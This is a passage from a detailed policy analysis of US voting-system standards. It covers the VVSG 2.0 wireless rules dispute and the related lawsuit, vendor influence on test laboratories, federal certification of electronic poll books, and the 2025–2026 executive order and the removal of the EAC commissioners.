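Most of the argument was about the new sentence, under which the requirement "does not prohibit wireless hardware within the voting system" if the hardware can't be used. The example given is a machine without wireless drivers, the software that operates the hardware. Critics thought the draft had banned the hardware altogether, because a machine with a wireless chip can connect as soon as someone installs a driver.

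The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) answered in its memo *Dispelling Misinformation about VVSG 2.0* that it had always meant vendors to disable wireless hardware, not remove it. The draft asked vendors to document how they had disabled it, which would have been pointless if the hardware was banned. The nonprofit Free Speech For People disagreed in its *Statement responding to EAC memo on VVSG 2.0* (2021), arguing that the EAC wouldn't have needed to add a sentence if the draft had already allowed the hardware.

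Free Speech For People and the EAC, on opposite sides of the dispute, both cited the technical committee's December 2019 meeting. Free Speech For People quoted a NIST representative who said, "We would remove that wireless capability from the voting system". The EAC described the same presentation as being about disabling wireless. "Capability" could mean either the wireless chip or the ability to use it.

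The EAC has the better argument about the draft. Two of its three examples, switching wireless devices off and unplugging their antennas, would leave hardware in the machine. But this doesn't explain the change from "capable of" to "configured to" in the rule on outside networks. A system that could connect to an outside network would have failed under the draft. It can pass under the final rule if its settings prevent the connection, and settings are easier to change than hardware.

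The EAC also understated the edits to the wireless requirement. Its court brief, *Defendant’s Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2021), lists three: a new section number, the copied list and the new sentence. It does not mention the added words "as provided in this section", which tie the ban to the methods that the section allows.

### Five meetings with manufacturers

Between the draft and the final text, EAC staff held five private teleconferences with manufacturers. The brief gives the dates as June 12 and 26 and July 10, 17 and 24, 2020. (The court's opinion dates the last one July 26, but that was a Sunday and the others were on Fridays.) Each lasted about an hour and had 30 to 35 participants: about 15 from the voting-system and technology industry, ten from the EAC, five from NIST and three from test laboratories.

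The EAC's executive director told the group that it could discuss "why perhaps you cannot build to some of these requirements". The staff would then do research, and the director would make a recommendation to the commissioners.

Four of the five meetings took place after the public comment period closed on June 22. Free Speech For People asked to join, and the EAC refused. That August, the group requested the EAC's correspondence with vendors, but it received nothing until after it sued for the records in 2021.

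In its memo, the EAC called the meetings a normal way to clarify comments it had already received. It wrote that manufacturers had no veto and that nobody could submit new comments after the deadline. But when a company is explaining why it can't meet a requirement, it's hard to tell whether it is clarifying an old comment or making a new one.

The EAC held the meetings because of its experience with version 1.1. In its brief, it attributes the lack of certified systems to standards that "proved impracticable to the relevant industry". This is probably not the full explanation, because the exemption for modified systems also let vendors avoid the new version. Either way, the EAC had good reason to worry about a repeat.

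It is much less clear that the meetings produced the wireless wording. Free Speech For People says the records it obtained show that negotiations with vendors led to significant changes. According to the EAC, NIST supplied the language for the discussion section after talks with EAC staff. The EAC also said Smartmatic was the only manufacturer to warn in public comments that the restriction might cause trouble for counties that send in unofficial results from remote places. Despite Smartmatic's warning, the final text still forbids certified systems from transmitting results wirelessly.

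Other edits are harder to defend on grounds of feasibility. The EAC dropped a rule against vendor logos on ballots, which any vendor could have followed. It also dropped a rule that certain cryptographic voting methods be open to public review for two years before certification. The EAC said that it and NIST had removed redundancies and clarified the text, but in its memo it defended only the wireless wording in detail.

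### Objections and reasons

The EAC posted the revised text on January 29, 2021, twelve days before the vote. More than 20 security experts and activists wrote to object on February 3. Free Speech For People accused the agency of an "attempted end-run around the Help America Vote Act". A bipartisan group of more than 20 members of Congress also objected, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Election Law Blog.

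Seven of the 35 members of the EAC's Board of Advisors, including its chair, Michael Yaki, also objected, writing that the agency had "substantially altered" the text they had approved, according to VOA's *Activists Complain of Weakened US Voting Security Standard*. Yaki asked for a postponement but withdrew the request after hearing the agency's explanation, though he was still concerned. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist on the technical committee, was surprised by the changes but didn't find them "catastrophic" and thought the vote should go ahead.

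Benjamin Hovland, the EAC's chair, argued that a ban on wireless hardware would force vendors to replace off-the-shelf parts with expensive custom ones. This could reduce competition in an industry that three companies already dominated. According to the memo, a ban would also be difficult to enforce, because laboratories would have to confirm that no wireless chip was present, and commercial parts sometimes contain undocumented chips. The EAC also pointed to other protections, such as paper records that voters can check.

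These are real technical reasons, so the change alone isn't good evidence of capture. Still, the change may not have been fully necessary. The EAC acknowledged that some version 1.0 machines had no wireless hardware, and VOA reported that California, Colorado, New York and Texas already banned wireless modems. Banning modems is easier than banning every chip, but the EAC could have banned modems and allowed disabled chips.

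Free Speech For People found another possible gap. The EAC's memo describes safeguards for machines "in an active voting configuration". That wording might allow someone to turn wireless on between elections to update software. The EAC wrote that it would revoke the certification of any manufacturer or jurisdiction that enabled wireless, but it could do so only if someone found out.

### The lawsuit

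In July 2021 Free Speech For People and Philip Stark, a member of the Board of Advisors, sued the EAC in federal court in Washington. They argued that HAVA required the agency to send the revised text back to its boards and the public, and that the private meetings violated the law on federal advisory committees. That law requires such committees to meet in public, keep minutes and have a balanced membership. The EAC replied that the advisory committee law didn't apply because it had sought individual opinions, not group advice.

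The court dismissed the case on August 28, 2026, without deciding whether the EAC had broken any law. It held that neither plaintiff had standing to challenge the text because neither had shown a concrete injury of their own. HAVA gives the right to review drafts to the Board of Advisors as a body, so Stark couldn't claim it as an individual. Free Speech For People's spending on advocacy didn't count as an injury.

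The complaint about the meetings was moot, because the group had stopped meeting in 2020 and the EAC said it didn't intend to reconvene the group. The plaintiffs predicted that the EAC would want vendors' advice for the next version too, but the court called this speculative.

The court also noted that no version of the guidelines had banned wireless hardware. Version 2.0 was therefore no weaker than earlier versions on that point, regardless of what its draft had meant.

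The EAC had also argued, more broadly, that because the guidelines are voluntary, adopting them is not an agency action that courts can review under federal administrative law. The court didn't need to decide this. If a court accepted that argument, a state could make the guidelines binding on its counties, but nobody could use that law to challenge how the EAC had written them.

### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

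Lenient testing could weaken the guidelines without any change to the text. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, so a laboratory has a reason to please them. Suppose a laboratory tests four new systems a year for $1 million each. If it fails one and the vendor takes its next product elsewhere, the laboratory loses a quarter of its income. It may lose nothing by passing a faulty system, unless the EAC notices.

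In the early years, outsiders could see little of this testing. The digital-rights group EFF described the review as largely closed and funded by vendors. The Colorado Independent's *Electronic voting machine lab suspended by feds over performance concerns* reported that manufacturers had required laboratories to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The EAC tries to limit vendors' influence by requiring each one to use a single laboratory per system. In 2007 it halted an application from the vendor Sequoia, which had chosen the laboratory iBeta but listed two competing laboratories as subcontractors (Route Fifty, *EAC halts certification of e-voting system*, 2007). Hancock, the head of certification, told the company that "even the appearance of manufacturer influence over the testing process is unacceptable". The rule prevents a vendor from seeking a better result from another laboratory midway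 through testing, but it can still choose a different one for its next system.

### Ciber

The EAC found serious problems as soon as it took over laboratory accreditation from the association of state election directors, which had never made the regular inspections it had planned. In July 2006 the EAC set up an interim program so that existing laboratories could continue until NIST was ready to recommend new ones. The EAC's assessor, Steven Freeman, visited Ciber, the country's largest tester of voting-machine software, and its partner Wyle in Huntsville, Alabama, that month.

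*Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (Freeman, 2006) found that Ciber had no standard test methods. Ciber either used the vendor's tests or wrote new ones for each product, so its results depended on how the vendor interpreted the standards. Its reports gave too little detail for a reader to tell whether it had finished the tests. Freeman also compared reports from both laboratories and found that neither had carried out certain tests because each expected the other to do so.

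Freeman also found that Ciber's voting practice was a small branch office that didn't follow its own quality procedures. The office's director blamed the parent company for not allowing enough staff time. Freeman recommended that Ciber continue only if Wyle or the parent company supported it.

The EAC accredited the laboratories Wyle and SysTest in August 2006 but withheld accreditation from Ciber. According to Wilkey (2007), in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER’s application*, the EAC told Ciber in September to develop standardized tests, check the quality of its work and stop relying on test plans that manufacturers suggested. A second assessment in December found significant improvements but also unresolved problems. Ciber responded in January but marked some answers "TBD".

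The public knew none of this when it voted in November 2006. The New York Times broke the story in January 2007, reporting that the EAC had acted the previous summer without disclosing the problem (*U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*, copied on Infowarrior). New York State then halted testing that Ciber was doing under a $3 million contract, according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*. The EAC was still declining to release its audit then.

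The EAC formally ended Ciber's interim application in June 2007. Davidson (2007), the agency's chair, told state officials and Congress that the reason was an unreported change in key staff, and mentioned the quality problems only as an additional issue. Wyle had announced hiring two people from Ciber, including the director of the practice Freeman had criticized. With so few experienced testers in the country, holding back a laboratory didn't necessarily keep its staff out of the program.

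By then the EAC had published the assessment reports. Ciber applied again under the permanent program, and the EAC accredited it in October 2008 on NIST's recommendation. The commissioners also approved on-site observation of its testing, according to the EAC's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008).

The Ciber case is strong evidence that testing had been weak, but not that vendors had asked for weak testing, since understaffing and poor management could have produced the same gaps. Still, a laboratory that borrows its tests from the company whose product it is testing loses much of its independence, whatever the reason.

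### SysTest

SysTest, which had passed the interim review that Ciber failed, had its accreditation suspended three weeks after Ciber was accredited. NIST had raised concerns in August 2008 and sent an eight-person team, including two EAC staff, to watch the laboratory at work in October. According to NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008), the testers appeared to be running the tests for the first time. Three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, tester error or unfamiliarity with the setup. The team had to point out some problems that the testers hadn't reported.

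SysTest's policy was to check its test methods while testing real voting equipment. NIST called this unacceptable because nobody could tell whether a failure came from the machine or the test. SysTest had also moved experienced staff from federal testing to state work.

One finding was that SysTest staff had given a client the impression that its equipment would pass. The laboratory called this an isolated and unintended incident. The Colorado Independent also reported that the EAC had investigated an allegation that the vendor ES&S had unduly influenced the laboratory.

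NIST reinstated SysTest's accreditation in February 2009, after a second visit. The laboratory had documented and validated its test methods, changed its staff and given them ethics training, according to NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009). NIST added that it had been concerned about the appearance of unethical communication and that nobody had alleged a direct breach. The EAC had separately suspended its own accreditation of SysTest and lifted that suspension on March 5, according to its *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories*.

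In both cases the regulators found the problems themselves and made the laboratory change its methods. Both suggest that the threat of losing accreditation can counteract the pressure to please vendors, provided someone watches the testing and doesn't just read reports. The EAC now follows the testing more closely, but vendors still choose and pay the laboratories.

The EAC could break that link by collecting the fee and assigning the laboratory itself. If only two or three laboratories were available, this would help less, because each would still depend on the same few vendors for its income.

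### Three companies

Three companies, ES&S, Hart and Liberty Vote, dominate the market. One study put their combined share at nearly 90 percent, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia voting overhaul could bring big payday to companies* (2026). Liberty Vote took Dominion's place among the three when it bought the company in October 2025.

A voluntary standard can spread quickly in such a market because persuading three companies is much easier than persuading fifty legislatures. If all three sold only version 2.0 systems and kept their present market shares, almost nine in ten new purchases would meet the standard even if no state changed its law.

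The same market makes it easy for vendors to delay. If all three wait, a state that requires the new version can buy only from smaller companies, which now serve about a tenth of the market and may not have a certified product. Each company also loses little by waiting, because counties replace equipment about once a decade and often prefer a supplier they know. Vendors can all delay without agreeing to do so, though Hart was an exception with version 2.0.

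Large buyers can in turn put pressure on vendors. Georgia's Dominion equipment, which includes about 30,000 machines, cost about $107 million, and the ten-year contract expires in 2029. State law requires federal certification. If Georgia insisted on version 2.0 for its next purchase, a vendor without a 2.0 certificate could not compete for one of the largest sales in the country.

Market concentration probably also affects the guidelines' text. There were so few manufacturers that the EAC could consult much of the industry in one telephone call, while the people who wanted a wireless ban were thousands of separate commenters. The small number of sellers also gave the EAC a reason to avoid requirements that might drive out the smaller ones, as Hovland's argument about competition shows.

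### Evidence against capture

Shanton's membership lists show no reserved seats for vendors on the technical committee that drafts the guidelines or on either advisory board, though the committee's technical experts could still come from industry. The lack of seats limits vendors' formal power, but it may also have moved their influence out of public view, because a vendor on the committee would have had to make its case in open meetings.

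Vendors benefit when states trust the guidelines, because a shared federal test spares them separate state tests. If the guidelines became obviously weak, more states might write their own, as California did. Vendors therefore have some reason to accept demanding requirements. Large vendors have another reason, because they can afford expensive testing more easily than newcomers can.

The content of version 2.0 is the best evidence against capture. The new version added software independence, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, besides a password, for critical operations) and separation from outside networks, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Major Updates of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0*. These changes required costly redesigns. In *FSFP's Statement on the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Vote* (2021), even Free Speech For People,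 which later sued the EAC, acknowledged "many significant steps forward".

The EAC has also acted against the largest vendor, ES&S. The Fulcrum's *Federal slap on the wrist for a voting equipment maker's misleading claims* reported that the EAC rebuked the company in 2020, after a complaint from Free Speech For People and another group. ES&S had marketed a scanner with an optional modem as federally certified, but the certificate didn't cover the version with the modem. The EAC made ES&S recall the marketing material and notify its customers, but it had no power to make counties stop using the machines.

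Vendors' influence is easier to see in the EAC's deadlines than in its requirements. In September 2021, more than a dozen experts asked the agency for a firm policy to phase out its old standards, according to Free Speech For People's *Experts Urge EAC to Enforce Firm Transition to New Voting System Standards* (2021). The EAC didn't deprecate version 1.0 until November 2023. Until then, a vendor that disliked a new requirement could keep bringing out systems built to version 1.0 instead of having to persuade the EAC to delete the requirement.

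## Electronic poll books, where federal guidance came after the products

An electronic poll book is a laptop, tablet or kiosk that poll workers use instead of a printed list of registered voters to check in voters. The worker looks up the voter's name, the device shows which ballot that voter should get, and the worker records that the voter received it. Some poll books hold a copy of the list that officials loaded before the election. Others stay connected to each other or to the registration database, so a voter who has checked in at one polling place can't check in again at another.

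The EAC adopted its first requirements for electronic poll books in 2024, when more than 2,000 counties, cities and towns were already using them. Before then, no state law cited a federal text on poll books, because none existed. Poll books therefore show how voluntary guidance fares in a market that has long operated without it.

### Why federal certification left them out

HAVA defines a voting system as the equipment used to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep audit records, which doesn't include checking in voters. Shanton notes that this definition doesn't formally apply to HAVA's provisions on voluntary guidelines, and that there was some discussion of extending version 2.0 of the guidelines to other election systems. The commissioners adopted a text that kept to HAVA's scope. Poll books had no federal guidelines, testing or certification until the EAC began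 its new program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Guidelines, Testing, and Certification for Electronic Poll Books (E-Poll Books)* (2023).

A faulty poll book can stop someone from voting, though it can't change a recorded vote. If a voter's record is missing, a poll worker may turn the voter away, and if the record lists the wrong precinct, the voter may get the wrong ballot. Some poll books also program the card that determines which ballot a voting machine displays.

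Use grew quickly anyway. In 2008, 829 jurisdictions in 23 states used electronic poll books, according to the EAC's *Electronic Poll Book Report* (2023). By 2022, 2,271 jurisdictions in 40 states did (counting the District of Columbia and the U.S. Virgin Islands). The EAC's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarizes the agency's national survey, reports that 39.9 percent of 6,461 jurisdictions used them in 2024, or about 2,580. Massachusetts used them for the first time that year, in 230 municipalities, equal to about three-quarters of the net increase since 2022.

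These figures understate how many voters encounter the devices, because small towns are more likely to use paper. Verified Voting's *Electronic Poll Book Use in the United States* (2020) found that 32 percent of jurisdictions, with 72 percent of registered voters, used them. The commissioners said in a March 2025 statement that 84 percent of jurisdictions used them, more than double the figure in their own survey. They gave no source, and the number is more plausible as a share of voters.

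### State rules without a federal text

In 2013, Indiana became the first state to certify poll books. Its law requires the secretary of state's approval, and a team at Ball State University tests the products. By 2022, 17 states required certification by statute and seven more by regulation, while 17 had no formal requirement.

State rules varied widely. California wrote its own technical requirements. The California Code of Regulations' *System Requirements* (2024) prohibits ever connecting a poll book to a voting system and requires the poll book to run for at least two hours on backup power. Iowa relies more on vendors' own assurances. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Certification of e-poll books* (2026) lets a vendor apply for temporary certification by stating in writing that its product meets the state's rules.

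For a pilot program, the New Jersey Department of State's *Electronic Poll Book Certification Regulations* (2023) allowed counties to use any poll book certified by Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas or Virginia. Those states' tests served the same purpose as a federal certificate for voting machines. Colorado, Michigan and Wisconsin instead required their jurisdictions to use software developed in-house.

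### The 2023 pilot

In 2021 the EAC created the Election Supporting Technology Evaluation Program to cover equipment outside the voting-system guidelines. It started with poll books and plans to cover systems that deliver blank ballots electronically, report results on election night or hold voter registrations. Mandiant, a security company, helped draft the security requirements for poll books, and NIST helped with accessibility.

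Two accredited laboratories, Pro V&V and SLI Compliance, then tested seven poll books against the draft between January and August 2023. Five came from companies, including ES&S, and two from election offices in North Carolina and Maricopa County, Arizona, that had built their own. The EAC's *Voluntary Electronic Poll Book Pilot Program Report* (2023) gives the average results for 168 requirements. The last row of the table below is the remainder.

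| Result | Average share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Passed | 51.7% |
| Failed because documents were missing or inadequate | 27.6% |
| Failed because the product lacked the feature | 15.7% |
| Had the feature, but testers found errors | About 5% |

The EAC concluded that manufacturers were "capable of meeting 95% of the requirements". It didn't show the calculation, but the first three rows add up to 95 percent. If that is how the EAC got the figure, it counted a poll book without multi-factor authentication as capable of meeting that requirement because the manufacturer could add the feature later. The figure would then be a forecast of what companies could build, and would give little support to the EAC's other conclusion, that the nation's poll books were "ready for use in elections today". The EAC acknowledges in the same report that most poll books on sale weren't designed to meet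 the draft.

The manufacturers said they could write the missing documents but had never needed to, because their customers hadn't asked for them. They also objected to building features their customers wouldn't use. Both election offices said they probably wouldn't apply for certification under the draft, because of the cost and because some requirements didn't apply to them.

When guidance comes after the products, its drafters may be tempted to describe what is already on sale. The EAC planned to keep the 14 requirements that every system passed unchanged. It planned a "major reconsideration" of 15 that only one system passed, including multi-factor authentication and usability tests with voters and election workers. The EAC still requires evidence from usability tests of both the voter's and the worker's role, though the manufacturer chooses who runs them.

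### What a certificate covers

The commissioners adopted the program in April 2024, and it opened the next month. Any company or election office that makes a poll book can apply. Testing works much as it does for voting systems. The manufacturer chooses and pays a laboratory, though the EAC may assign another if that one is too busy. Version 1.0 of the requirements covers functions, security and accessibility.

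A pass means the version tested met the requirements that applied to it. Some requirements apply only if the manufacturer intends to market the feature they cover, so two certified poll books may have passed different tests. A buyer has to read the scope attached to each certificate to see what the laboratory tested.

The EAC can update these requirements more easily than the voting-system guidelines, which only the commissioners can change. The EAC's *Voluntary Electronic Poll Book Certification Requirements (VEPBCR)* (2026) requires staff to review them every year and allows staff to make minor technical changes under the executive director. So staff have still been able to correct small faults since the commissioners' removal in July 2026.

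### Certified products and the states that require them

The first certificate went to Poll Pad, an iPad application from KNOWiNK. The dates come from a list by the EAC (2026), except the last system's, which comes from an August 2026 bulletin.

| System | Application accepted | Certified | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll Pad 3.6 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 8 months |
| Poll Pad 4.0.2 | July 2025 | December 2025 | 5 months |
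| Poll Pad 4.2.1 (a modification) | January 2026 | April 2026 | 3 months |
| Tenex Precinct Central Touchpad 6.1.3 | March 2026 | By August 2026 | Under 6 months |

By early December 2026, the EAC's *Voluntary Electronic Poll Book Certification Program* page gave totals of five certified systems, two under test and five registered manufacturers. The fifth certificate is probably for another Poll Pad update, which KNOWiNK had submitted by May.

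The first poll book certificate came ten months after the commissioners adopted the requirements, compared with 53 months for version 2.0 of the voting-system guidelines. Poll books are simpler products that often run on ordinary tablets, and the pilot draft had 168 requirements, while version 2.0 has more than 1,000. The laboratories had also practiced on seven systems, including an earlier version of the Poll Pad. The EAC didn't publish pilot scores by manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell how much KNOWiNK had to change the Poll Pad to pass.

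State law has moved more slowly. Two states clearly require the federal text, both through their election boards' certification rules. The EAC (2025) announced in March 2025 that North Carolina, which had taken part in the pilot, was the first. According to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Electronic Poll Books* page, a laboratory must test each product to the "most current version" of the requirements, so the rule changes whenever the federal text does. All 100 counties use the state's own software to check in early voters, so the rule probably affects mainly companies that sell poll books for election day.

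Virginia's rule is stricter and tied to a specific version. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Electronic Pollbook Certification Standard* (2026) requires a vendor to present an EAC certificate for version 1.0 before the state will review its product. When the state board adopted the standard on March 25, 2026, KNOWiNK made every EAC-certified poll book, so no other company could meet the condition for a new approval until Tenex received its certificate that summer.

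Other states may follow. Kansas told the EAC in 2022 that the federal requirements would inform its own certification. But most states that certify poll books wrote their rules before the federal requirements existed and would have to amend those rules to cite them.

### A faster method from outside government

Poll book software changes often. KNOWiNK submitted four versions of Poll Pad to the EAC in about two years, and fully testing each one would be slow and expensive. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, began working on this problem in 2019, before the EAC had a program. Its method is called Rapid Architecture-Based Election Technology Verification, or RABET-V. The center's *RABET-V Final Pilot Summary and Next Steps* (2023) presents the method as an alternative to "monolithic and lengthy" testing of finished systems.

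Reviewers first score how well the company develops software, including how it controls changes and chooses outside components. They then score the product's design, which rates higher if its security functions are separate from everything else. The first version gets a full test. The two scores and the type of change determine which of three levels of testing each later version needs, and reviewers don't repeat earlier steps that the change doesn't affect. A software tool compares the old and new code to find changes to security functions.

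Suppose a company with high scores changes how its poll book displays directions to a polling place. If the tool finds no change to security functions, testers might check only that feature. If the company instead replaced the login system, testers would review the design again and test much more. A company with low scores would face heavier testing even for changing how directions are displayed.

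The center tried the method in 2020 on two poll books and one system for reporting election-night results, from two companies. Wilson (2021), who directs election security at the center, reported in *RABET-V Pilot Update and SolarWinds Mitigations* that evaluators had successfully assessed all three, and concluded that high-scoring products would get through later reviews faster. Wilson gave no testing times, costs or counts of faults found. The results show that the method can be carried out, but not that it is faster than ordinary testing or catches as many problems. The EAC approved Poll Pad 4.2.1 in three months, which suggests that conventional certification can be fairly quick for an update.

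So far, RABET-V seems to supplement federal certification more than compete with it. The vendor Enhanced Voting says all three of its main products have been through RABET-V, and calls it the only nationwide program for products such as electronic ballot delivery and results reporting. The EAC has piloted testing for ballot delivery, but its permanent program covers only poll books. The center has since opened RABET-V to any technology product.

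### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

| Measure | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Named in law | At least two states, North Carolina and Virginia |
| Required by law | The same two, for products seeking state approval |
| Met by a product on sale | Yes, five certified systems from at least two companies |
| Met by products in actual use | Unknown |

KNOWiNK applied in June 2024, nine months before the EAC announced the first state adoption, so a market leader may seek a federal certificate before any state requires one. But twenty-four states already required some form of certification, and a federal test report could help a company in those states too.

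State requirements may matter more for the companies that come later. The EAC accepted Tenex's application three weeks before Virginia adopted its standard, and VR Systems, another poll book company, applied three months afterward. Vendors may have known Virginia's plans in advance, so both companies could have been responding to the state, but two applications are weak evidence.

Nobody has published a count of certified poll books in use. The last national survey covered November 2024, before any poll book was certified. The EAC's *Electronic Poll Books (EPBs) Usage* (2025) provides enough data to estimate a rough upper limit. KNOWiNK accounted for 61 percent of the reported use of commercial poll books and Tenex for 9 percent. If all their customers had since installed certified versions, about a fifth of all jurisdictions would be using one, or half of those with any electronic poll book.

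Counties could reach that ceiling much sooner than they could replace their voting machines, since many would need only a software update. They could also drop below it quickly, because a certificate covers a particular version and the next update may not be certified. Nearly a quarter of the jurisdictions with electronic poll books use in-house systems, and in May 2026 the EAC listed no in-house system as certified or under test.

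## Presidential control of the guidelines in 2025 and 2026

Under HAVA, the president's only role in the voting-system guidelines is to appoint the EAC's commissioners with the Senate's consent. President Donald Trump claimed a larger role in March 2025, when he told the commissioners in Executive Order 14248 what to change in version 2.0 and what to do with certificates the agency had already issued. Federal judges ruled against the order, and in July 2026 the president removed the commissioners.

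### What the order told the EAC to do

Section 4(b) of the order has two parts. The first told the EAC to start amending version 2.0 to provide that voting systems should give voters a paper record they can check, and should not count votes from a barcode or QR code on the ballot. The order made an exception where a code is necessary to accommodate voters with disabilities. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the barcode rule without the exception.

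The barcode rule is aimed at certain ballot-marking devices. A voter chooses candidates on a screen, and the device prints the choices on paper. Some devices print the candidates' names along with a code, and the scanner reads only the code. If a voter chooses Garcia and a faulty device prints "Garcia" but encodes Lee, the voter will see the correct name, but the scanner will count a vote for Lee.

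Officials can catch this error with an audit that compares the printed names with the machine count, so a device that prints codes can still be software-independent under version 2.0. But they catch it only if they do the audit. If the scanner reads the same words as the voter, as Hart's Vanguard does, this error can't happen.

The second part of section 4(b) gave the EAC 180 days, until September 21, 2025, to review voting systems, recertify them under the new standards "if appropriate", and take action to rescind all certificates based on earlier standards. Read literally, the last requirement covered every certificate the EAC had issued, including those under version 2.0, which would have become an earlier standard once the commissioners amended it.

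The schedule was unrealistic. HAVA's advisory boards must have a draft for at least 90 days before the commissioners vote. That left at most 90 days to write the amendments, hold the vote, prepare the laboratories and recertify the country's voting equipment. Testing Vanguard alone took eleven months. If the EAC had rescinded the old certificates on time, the United States would probably have had no federally certified voting system that fall.

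The order also used federal grants to put pressure on states. Section 4(d) told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to "heavily prioritize compliance" with version 2.0 when they considered security grants for election offices. This kind of pressure was new, because HAVA's own grants had never required a VVSG certificate. But when the president signed the order, election offices could not yet buy a system certified to version 2.0, because none existed.

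### The EAC's response and version 2.1

The EAC did not carry out the mass rescission. Its January 2026 list still had 81 certificates to version 1.0. By September 2025, the agency had consulted its advisory boards about that part of the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a representative said these talks fell within the 180-day window.

The agency moved faster on the guidelines. On May 27, 2025, its commissioners unanimously approved a policy supporting voting systems that keep a paper record of every vote. The agency then sent a draft of version 2.1 to its technical committee for a meeting on July 2.

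Part of the draft was routine. It added new data formats from NIST and took account of questions that had come up about version 2.0. The changes that responded to the order were modest:

- **Paper records.** Version 2.0 lets a vendor achieve software independence with either paper records or a cryptographic method. The draft would require cryptographic systems to produce paper records too. Nobody sells such a system, so the change would affect no product on the market.
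- **Barcodes.** The EAC said version 2.0 already contained the order's rule. Only electronic devices can print these codes, and all such devices must meet the accessibility requirements. The draft would state this position explicitly.

The EAC's position on paper is sound, because version 2.0 already required paper records in practice. Its position on barcodes is harder to accept, because if every device that prints codes counts as an accessibility device, the exception covers everything the rule was meant to stop. In Washington State, for example, any voter may use an accessible voting unit, and at least one county's units put votes in a barcode, so a voter there with no disability could still cast a barcode ballot.

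The draft drew objections before the committee met. CREW (2025), a watchdog group, wrote that the EAC seemed to have rushed it and had marked the changes inaccurately. In one requirement, the draft showed the words "for accessibility purposes" as deleted from version 2.0, which had never contained them. State election officials and attorneys general, in *State EOs and AGs VVSG Public Comment* (2025), accused the EAC of trying to force the committee to help carry out an unlawful order.

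The committee put off its vote, and the EAC scheduled three working sessions on the draft. At the last session, on September 17, 2025, participants discussed a revised text. Version 2.1 was still a draft in January 2026. Since July the EAC has had no commissioners to adopt it, so the routine corrections are delayed along with the disputed ones.

### The court rulings

The first final ruling concerned a different section of the order, which directed the EAC to require documentary proof of citizenship on the national mail voter registration form. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on October 31, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that the president lacks authority to direct changes to federal election procedures. The Constitution gives that responsibility to the states and Congress.

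Washington and Oregon challenged Section 4(b) in a suit before Judge John Chun in Seattle. Neither state had 2.0 systems when they sued. They argued that the certification requirements would injure them because federal certification of new systems would take years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Strikes Citizenship Proof for Mail-In Voter Registration*.

Chun ruled on January 9, 2026, that section 4(b) and four other sections violated the separation of powers. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order re: Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), permanently barred the defendants, including the EAC and its commissioners, from carrying out those sections in any way that would harm the two states.

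The government's main argument about the registration form was that the president can tell the EAC what to write. It reasoned that the EAC exercises executive power when it uses the authority Congress gave it to write the form, and that the president controls the executive branch. The same argument would apply to the guidelines.

Chun replied that Congress had set up the EAC as an independent, bipartisan body, required three votes for any action and prescribed the procedure for changing the form. The government had relied on Supreme Court cases about presidents dismissing officials, but Chun wrote that the Court had removed limits on dismissal in those cases without giving the president an agency's rulemaking power.

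The injunction protects only Washington and Oregon. The court also didn't decide whether barcodes are a good idea, so future commissioners could still restrict them by following HAVA's procedure.

The government appealed in March 2026, and in May the appeals court paused the case at both sides' request, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Washington v. Trump*. Chun had allowed the states' challenge to section 4(d) to go forward, but the states had meanwhile dropped it, so their suit will not settle whether a president can use security grants to promote the guidelines.

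### The removals of July 2026

Donald Palmer, a Republican commissioner, resigned on April 30, 2026. On July 9, the president's personnel office emailed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, to end their appointments "effective immediately", according to *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* (Huseman, 2026). Three sources inside the agency told Huseman that the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, was allowed to resign.

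The White House said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. It cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling rolled back 90 years of precedent that had protected officials of independent agencies from dismissal at will, according to ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms* (2026).

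The White House didn't accuse any commissioner of misconduct. It also didn't explain in its statement how the commissioners, who had unanimously backed paper records a year earlier, were not aligned with election security.

Raw Story's *Trump weighed national emergency to bypass election agency before firing leaders* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report in which four anonymous sources said the White House had spent months looking for ways around the EAC's guidelines for voting machines. This is a secondhand account of unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of motive.

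Democratic leaders called the firings an attempt to seize control of elections before the midterms. Michael Waldman, who heads the Brennan Center for Justice, said Congress had deliberately made the agency bipartisan and that the removals left it "unable to carry out its major responsibilities".

The removals also made the president's own order harder to carry out. *Slaughter* concerns who may serve on a commission and doesn't change HAVA's requirement of three votes to adopt guidelines. The president had just dismissed the only people who could cast those votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) notes that amending the VVSG appears to be among the actions the EAC says it can't take without commissioners.

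The president would have to fill at least three seats before a new text could be adopted. Under HAVA, the leaders of both parties in Congress recommend candidates, and the Senate must confirm them. The act also appears to limit each party to two seats. If the president respected that limit, at least one of the three votes needed would have to come from outside his party.

### What stops and what continues

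The EAC has now lost its quorum three times. The first gap, from 2010 to 2015, delayed version 1.1 of the guidelines and a new laboratory, and the second lasted from March 2018 to February 2019. In August 2026 the agency published an overview of what it may do without commissioners. The table draws on later accounts of that overview, the Institute for Responsive Government's analysis, and the EAC's rules.

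| Needs three commissioners | Staff can continue |
|---|---|
| Adopting or amending the VVSG | Certifying systems to versions already adopted |
| Accrediting a laboratory or revoking its accreditation | Reviewing test plans and reports from accredited laboratories |
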